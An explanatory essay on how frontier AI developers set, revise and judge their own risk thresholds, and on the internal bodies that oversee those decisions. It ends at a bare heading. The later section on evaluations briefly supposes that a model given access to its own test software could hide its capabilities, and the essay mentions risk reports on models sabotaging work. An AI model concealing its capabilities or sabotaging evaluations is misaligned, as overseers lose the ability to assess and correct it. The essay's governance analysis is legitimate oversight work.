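# Who judges when AI danger justifies action? Developers' self-set risk thresholds and the checks on them

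## What are self-set risk thresholds and preemptive action?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy listing the dangers they test their models for and the steps they will take if they find them. Most frameworks contain thresholds, the points past which the company will treat a model as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or a halt. The thresholds are self-set because the company that builds the model also chooses them, and it usually decides whether the model has crossed them. Strengthening safeguards or halting in response is preemptive action, a step taken to prevent harm that someone foresees.

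### One company, four decisions

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model named Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattack, the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of testing. OpenAI was worried about what Astra might do and did not point to any harm it had already done.

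Four separate decisions lie behind that announcement, and a company can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

OpenAI set its own risk thresholds in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025. Under this policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or define "hardened".

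Someone then has to measure the model. OpenAI relied on its own evaluations and "expert assessments", and did not name the experts. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) describes them as coming from outside the company, so OpenAI may have had help at this stage. But OpenAI ran the process, and testing by government agencies and AI safety organisations had been promised but not yet done.

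Someone has to judge whether test results mean that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance that point towards a threshold, but makes the decision by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In August its conclusion was "cannot rule out", which is weaker than "has reached". It moved to the stronger wording for Astra on 1 September. Other developers have also used the weaker wording. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025).

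The last step is the response. For a model at Critical, OpenAI's own policy is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that fell short of its newly tightened security requirements, but continued other work on the model under closer monitoring. Perhaps "cannot rule out" did not yet trigger the halt, or perhaps the new controls satisfied the policy. Either reading is arguable, and OpenAI itself decided which to apply.

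So one company set the threshold, measured the model, judged the result and chose what to do. People often call this self-certification, meaning that the party bound by a standard decides whether it has met it. That term covers only part of what happened, because a firm can certify itself against a standard that someone else wrote. In older industries, someone else usually wrote the standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists regulators in nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space that require or recommend specific limits on risk.

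METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are also on the list. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but still lets them define the thresholds inside it.

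### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's Critical line is a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much, expressed as a probability and a severity. The two are easy to confuse, and OpenAI itself once called capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

A developer worried about attacks on power grids could set a capability threshold, under which the model counts as dangerous if, working alone, it breaks into at least three of ten replicas of a power company's control network. Or it could set a risk threshold, under which releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of a week-long blackout in a million homes by more than one in 1,000.

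The company can check the capability threshold by testing the model on ten replicas, but checking the risk threshold takes numbers that no test of the model will supply. Suppose its staff guess that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model and could not manage it otherwise. They think each group has a one in 100 chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and that a group that gets past them has a one in 100 chance of bringing down a real grid. The added risk is then roughly 20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one in 500. That is twice the limit, so the company holds the model back. If a colleague then persuades them that only two such groups exist, the estimate drops to one in 5,000 and the company can release the same model. The decision depends on the number of groups, which nobody at the company is in a good position to know.

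Companies prefer capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks, mainly because risk is hard to estimate reliably. Koessler and colleagues judge current estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and researchers still poorly understand why AI systems fail. Testing what a model can do is also hard, but the results are much less uncertain.

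Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. People care about harm, and capability is only a stand-in for it, sometimes a poor one. A model with dangerous capabilities may cause little harm if malicious people cannot get access to it or if their targets have strong defences. Risk thresholds also let a company measure different dangers on one scale, such as expected deaths, and so hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard. Capability thresholds in the two fields may correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. And a company that commits to a number beforehand will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the company could still skew its risk estimate to stay under the number.

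Other industries have numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two figures, the usual approach requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

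No frontier developer has published anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practice in high-risk industries, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it gives no probability and undertakes only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept one chance in a hundred of such a disaster or one in a million. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company in this position still sets a risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards it settles for, and that outsiders then struggle to examine that tolerance or notice when it loosens.

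The two kinds of threshold can work together. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then trace how a model could lead to harm and work out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company tests against day to day. The imaginary grid developer would start from its limit of one in 1,000 and ask how many replica networks a model must break into before the risk might exceed it. The developer would still have to guess the number of attackers, but it would do so while setting the threshold rather than when a finished model is ready for release.

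Most of this would be familiar to safety engineers, since international safety standards already define risk by the probability and severity of harm. AI developers have been slow to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established risk management and may even undermine it.

### Acting before the harm

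A threshold matters because it affects what a developer does or declines to do. The developer can restrain its own model, go ahead because of a rival, or act against a user. Each decision relies on a forecast that may be wrong, and different people bear the consequences of a mistake in each case.

Restraint means pausing training, delaying a release or locking away some of a model's abilities. If the danger was never real, much of the loss falls on the developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November OpenAI was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Customers lose out too, as OpenAI's *Path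 to Astra* (2026) conceded that the company's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. The people affected include agencies and businesses trying to close security holes before attackers find them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the developer restrains itself too little, the losses fall on whoever the model harms.

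A developer that goes ahead because of a rival relies on a different forecast, that a more reckless developer will create the danger anyway, so holding back would achieve nothing or make matters worse. OpenAI's framework contains a narrow version of this reasoning. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The broader argument, that a careful company should build something dangerous first because a careless one otherwise will, requires no such confirmation. If the careless rival never appears, or was never as close as it seemed, the developer still has a product to sell, but the public bears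 an unnecessary risk.

The remaining kind of action is taken against users. Developers monitor how people use their models, and some of what they see looks like preparation for a crime. OpenAI's examples of safeguards include blocking users and organisations, sometimes permanently, and widening the channels for passing cases to law enforcement. If the alarm is false, the company loses one customer. The customer, who may be a novelist or a security researcher with a good reason for asking, may suffer far more, particularly if the police become involved. If the company sees a real threat and does nothing, the victims will probably be people who have never dealt with it.

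### Judging one's own case

There is an old legal rule that no one should be a judge in their own case; lawyers still cite it in Latin, *nemo judex in causa sua*. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court. Nobody has to suspect the judge of dishonesty for the rule to apply. A stake in the outcome is enough, and a frontier developer ruling on its own model has a large one. It also holds more of the process than any judge does, since it wrote the law, gathers the evidence and chooses the sentence. (When a developer acts against a user, the case is partly somebody else's, although the company's reputation may hang on the result.)

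One argument for letting developers judge is that in a new field they may be the only ones able to. A developer has the model, the test results and the usage records before anyone else does. OpenAI reached its August finding on Astra within days of running the tests. On this view, disqualifying the developer would leave no judge, or one who does not understand the evidence.

Developers are better placed to make some decisions about risk thresholds than others. Koessler and colleagues write that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on where society is vulnerable. The developer's advantage is obvious for measuring a model but much less obvious for setting a threshold, because how much danger the public should live with is not a fact about the model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators to have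 the most legitimacy to set that limit, though they also urge companies to start experimenting with limits of their own. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and what to do about it, requires both kinds of knowledge.

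## How do developers write and change their own thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that does AI research. If a model helps build its successor, that successor may arrive sooner and may in turn speed up the one after. New abilities could then arrive faster than people can test them or guard against them. The three companies describe this danger quite differently, and each leaves a good deal to decide after the evidence has been collected.

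### Three texts for one danger

Each company looks for two things: a model that can do its researchers' jobs, and research that goes much faster because of AI.

The three companies' thresholds for automating AI research are fairly similar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets it at "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI does not define.

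They differ much more on speed. Anthropic's test is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase, sustained for several months. A jump like the one between its models o1 and o3 must take a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind gives no number and asks whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching High triggers only tighter security, while Critical calls for a halt.

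In November 2026 METR published figures that can be compared with these thresholds, from an 11-week investigation into how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. That pace would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level. It is almost at Anthropic's threshold, which lies within the confidence interval. Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that it does or doesn't cross its own threshold, depending on how it interprets "substantially".

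Anthropic's test is the most exact of the three on speed, but it still rests on several judgements, including what counts as a normal year. In the company's example of the doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

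In February 2026 Anthropic named 2018 to 2024 as the baseline for judging whether its progress had sped up. The July text requires a doubling of both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index from 2018 to 2024, 15 a year after it bought more chips, and 25 a year once AI began helping with the research. The latest rate is two and a half times the first but only two thirds faster than the second, so whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. The choice matters in practice because Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident a speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

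Anthropic must also judge it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. It can base all these judgments on what it expects as well as what it has observed.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the model is far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert. This makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but it could also be used to silence one that was working. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, found the April 2026 text better than its predecessor but still reliant on internal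 judgement, with little external accountability.

Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues gave every company a low score for defining its risk tolerance, which points to the same lack of detail.

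### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than the other two, and it publishes a dated log of the changes. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under it, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

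The first version also named its tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that preset tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both points are fair, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to show that a model fails the requirement, because the strength of an argument is more open to dispute than a failed test.

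The same update turned one threshold into a checkpoint. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. After the change, such a model would trigger only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level needed the stronger safeguards.

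Anthropic also disclosed that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to show that models would have to scale up sixfold before reaching a threshold, the safety margin its policy required. The new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic (2026) says that the delay improved the tests, that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, and that the lapses posed minimal risk. We know about the lapses only because Anthropic reported them. Still, because it relaxed the requirements after missing them, Anthropic should expect questions about whether it did so because of what it had learned or because they were inconvenient.

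The threshold for automated research has changed more than any other:

| Date | Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development (a new threshold) |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
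| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, but Anthropic specifies that it means overall progress and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | AI that merely keeps progress steady, when it would otherwise have slowed, does not count |

Anthropic itself concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows that the approval rule goes back at least to the October 2024 rewrite. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and leaves approval to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. Neither company needs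 anyone outside its own structure to agree before it changes a threshold.

### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and removed the promise to pause. It divided the rest into things it would do whatever other companies did and recommendations for the industry, which it would not commit to following alone. To replace the promise, it committed to publishing a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report giving its assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead.

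Anthropic's main public reason for the rewrite was that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, possibly for years, because Karnofsky saw no other way to reach the required level of security in time. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

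It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves room for such pressure to affect the decision. Anthropic could not rule out the danger when it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this kind of uncertainty to last a long time, and argued that a company that paused during it might appear to be raising a false alarm.

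His diagnosis is convincing, since anyone who stands to lose a great deal by saying "yes" has a reason to say "not yet". But Anthropic could have addressed this by keeping the expensive consequence and giving the decision to someone who would not bear the cost. Instead, it made the consequence less expensive and kept the decision for itself. Karnofsky answers that rigid promises can commit a company to steps that turn out to do little for safety, and that people then work to satisfy the letter of those promises. He accepts that looser policies leave more room for motivated reasoning.

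In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first. They argue that a company that broke a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but that admitting to unacceptable danger in a risk report and going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

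Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. A footnote in the old policy, which many readers had missed, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund concluded that being honest about this was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. The rewrite did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and the new reports cover some models that Anthropic uses internally and has never released. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

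Karnofsky's argument was tested nine months later. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. Eight days earlier, it had said only that it "may imminently" do so. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the declaration, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

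This roughly fits Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared a crossing early, based on a forecast, once declaring one no longer meant stopping. But it could also have done so because a crossing no longer mattered very much. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but no halt. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk, whatever its safety policy requires. We can't tell these explanations apart from one declaration alone.

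The public cannot check the forecast either. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen far more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

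### Has the company learned something, or moved the line?

Outsiders can see when a company changed a threshold, but not why. A change made long before any model is near the threshold is easier to trust, because the company does not yet know which model will benefit. The company needs a much better explanation if it makes the change just before or just after a model would have crossed the old threshold.

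The timing of the February rewrite counts against it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, the one about entry-level researchers. It added that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it abolished the lower threshold and kept only the higher one. It also dropped its obligation to make a full argument that it had dealt with the risks of a model past the lower threshold.

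Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt it. Anthropic had also stopped relying solely on the doubtful assessments, and published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. But outsiders have only the company's word for how the rewrite came about. The new risk reports did not immediately resolve the doubts either. METR reviewed the February 2026 edition in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

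The timing of the July revision looks worse than its substance. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR later read her colleagues' findings up to October and thought the threshold looked already crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

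A result of 1.97 is so close to the threshold that almost any change of wording could matter. The main July change excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Anthropic's progress was speeding up, so the exclusion probably did not affect the verdict, but the timing of the edit was still unfortunate.

A company could remove much of the doubt by judging the same model under the old and new text and publishing both results. If the results agree, the change had no effect on that model. If not, the company has to explain why the old threshold was wrong. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, which would make this easier.

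April's revision shows what a comparison like this might find. The February wording could mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose progress. Employees using its most capable internal model later told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reported. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic had passed the productivity threshold long before, while the progress threshold was still a close call. Anthropic has a good reason for its choice, since doubling the work put into research doesn't necessarily double the results, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it raised the threshold considerably for anyone who had taken the February wording to mean productivity.

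If the first thresholds were honest guesses, some should turn out to be too strict and others too lax, so later changes should loosen some and tighten others. Anthropic's changes fit this pattern only in part. It has added new thresholds, including the one for automated research and another for help to state weapons programmes, and has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But when a model was close to a threshold, or a safeguard was about to take effect, the changes mostly favoured the company. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stronger security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the model's protections, and that theft by a few employees would add little.

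This pattern suggests bad faith but doesn't prove it. A company that starts out deliberately cautious will mostly loosen its rules as it learns, even if it is sincere. An outsider would want to know whether Anthropic said in advance that a threshold was conservative and what evidence would lead the company to relax it. For the abandoned self-copying threshold, Anthropic gave its explanation afterwards.

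OpenAI, by contrast, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 while it was rewriting its framework. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Sixteen months later it was still rewriting the document, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

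OpenAI had intended to rewrite the threshold when a model was close to reaching it, but Astra therefore met a line that OpenAI had drawn more than a year earlier. This was better for outsiders than the plan would have been, because a company that rewrites a threshold just before a model reaches it invites the suspicion that it wrote the new text around the model. The rewrite now raises a problem too, since OpenAI knows exactly which model the new rules will have to accommodate.

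In August 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically had not. He would prefer that they honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. So far Anthropic's November declaration is evidence against the first prediction, because the company said it had met the threshold without changing its wording. Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, aimed at keeping humans in control of how it develops its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. If that update changes the threshold for automated research, readers can compare the new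 wording with the version Anthropic has already said it meets.

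## Who inside the company decides that a threshold has been crossed?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, although at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares that decision. Specialists test the model beforehand, and colleagues criticise their findings. The board usually becomes involved after the decision, and its power to change the outcome differs between the two companies.

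### Anthropic's two deciders

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's next threshold for either AI research or weapons of mass destruction. The biology, cyber and newly formed Takeoff Intel teams tested the model and wrote a report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, looked for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the report and the criticism, and decided that the model had crossed neither threshold. Anthropic described these steps in the model's system card, a document developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

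Anthropic has since rewritten its policy but kept this order for its risk reports. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report, colleagues comment on it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for their views. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any plans that depend on it. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. Anthropic does not specify who appoints the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

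The officer also helps propose changes to the policy, interprets it when the wording is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it. One person who knows the whole policy can settle questions quickly and consistently. But an employee who thinks the officer has misread a rule is questioning the person whose job is to interpret it.

The Trust is more independent. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. They receive regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. None of these powers lets them block a model directly. Directors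 can replace a chief executive whose judgement they no longer trust, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one model.

The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already cause. This is a good place for a check, because a company could justify almost any release by arguing that others are doing it anyway. However, the chief executive and the officer need this approval only if they conclude that the danger is high but that rivals make it unavoidable. They can still go ahead on their own authority if they conclude that the danger is low in absolute terms, so the rule may recreate a little of the pressure that Karnofsky described under the old policy.

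The Trust has more power when Anthropic leaves information out of a public risk report. Once a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on it whose public version omits important information. The Trust can decide by itself that the omitted information is important, as can the board, the chief executive or the officer.

### OpenAI's advisers and Google DeepMind's councils

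OpenAI's internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The group uses one document, on what a model can do, to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or more evidence is needed, such as testing by outside experts. It uses a second document, on the safeguards, to judge whether they reduce the risk enough, and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

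The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can accept a risk that the group advised against. It can also decide without involving the group, which OpenAI writes "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The rule makes sense in an emergency, when the chief executive should be able to shut down a dangerous model without waiting for a committee. But it also allows the chief executive to launch a model before the committee has finished. OpenAI could have let leadership stop a model alone but required the committee's agreement to release one. With that veto, a cautious committee could hold back a useful model on weak evidence. The veto might also achieve little while the chief executive chooses the committee's members.

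OpenAI's board has stronger written powers than Anthropic's Trust. The board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that this committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Under the framework published two months after that update, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But directors can use these powers in time only if they learn of a problem before the release, and they depend heavily on leadership to tell them.

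Neither company's policy documents mention an occasion when one of these bodies blocked a model. The bodies may still have had influence, because the public would not see a recommendation to wait that the chief executive accepted. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it wrote only that the evidence "led us to conclude" that the company could not rule out the Critical level. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and was safe enough to release, again writing "we" without identifying the decision-makers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group pushed for the slowdown, agreed to it or heard about it later.

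Google DeepMind discloses less. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three examples of bodies that would review and approve its plans when a model set off an alert: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The April 2026 version does not name the responsible bodies. An outsider therefore cannot tell who appoints the reviewers, what they see or whether they have ever refused a model.

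### When the tests run out

A test can help show that a model is below a threshold only while the model still fails it. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing most of Anthropic's tests for AI research. In one, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast with an experimental set of tools and 190 times as fast with the standard ones. In another test, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, where a fourfold speedup represented four to eight hours of expert work.

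Results like these could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, which involves vague goals and weeks of work, but they did not prove that it could. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around the model. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

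Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic said each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

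That figure was not quite accurate. Anthropic later told METR, which reviewed the survey, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

A more basic flaw in the follow-up is that Anthropic did not report checking the answers of the eleven who said "unlikely", some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Rechecking only the worrying answers can reduce their number but not increase it.

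METR thought the choice of answers was a bigger problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, and the result would still have been unanimous in Anthropic's favour. By the standard Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025, a 40% chance would hardly have counted as ruling out the danger. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, asking more people and using more neutral wording, since the survey had introduced its main question as one about abilities "we don't expect to see".

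Anthropic did not set a pass mark in advance. It said only that it would expect many people across most or all parts of the company to answer "yes" if a model had crossed the threshold. So it isn't clear whether five firm "yes" answers would have changed the decision. Staff may also be poor judges of these questions. The same 16 people's estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

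The answer made little difference in this case, because Anthropic already had the level of security that the threshold required. The threshold also required a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic prepared one anyway. METR also agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, although it relied on its own tests and on months of public use rather than on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review written at the time of the release, thezvi thought Anthropic had been right to go ahead but that its system for deciding had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

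Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. This weakens the evidence because a model with harmful goals could use that access to hide what it can do. Anthropic found no sign of such goals and did not consider the risk significant, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

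The February rewrite kept only the threshold for faster progress, so Anthropic has used other kinds of argument for later models. *Section 2*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model improved faster than the previous trend and that Anthropic attributed the gain to human research rather than to AI. Outsiders can check that attribution less easily than a test score, because only people inside the company know where its ideas came from.

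Claude Opus 4.8 needed less argument because Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. If the stronger model is safe enough, a weaker one probably is too, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

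### Deciding that a rule does not apply

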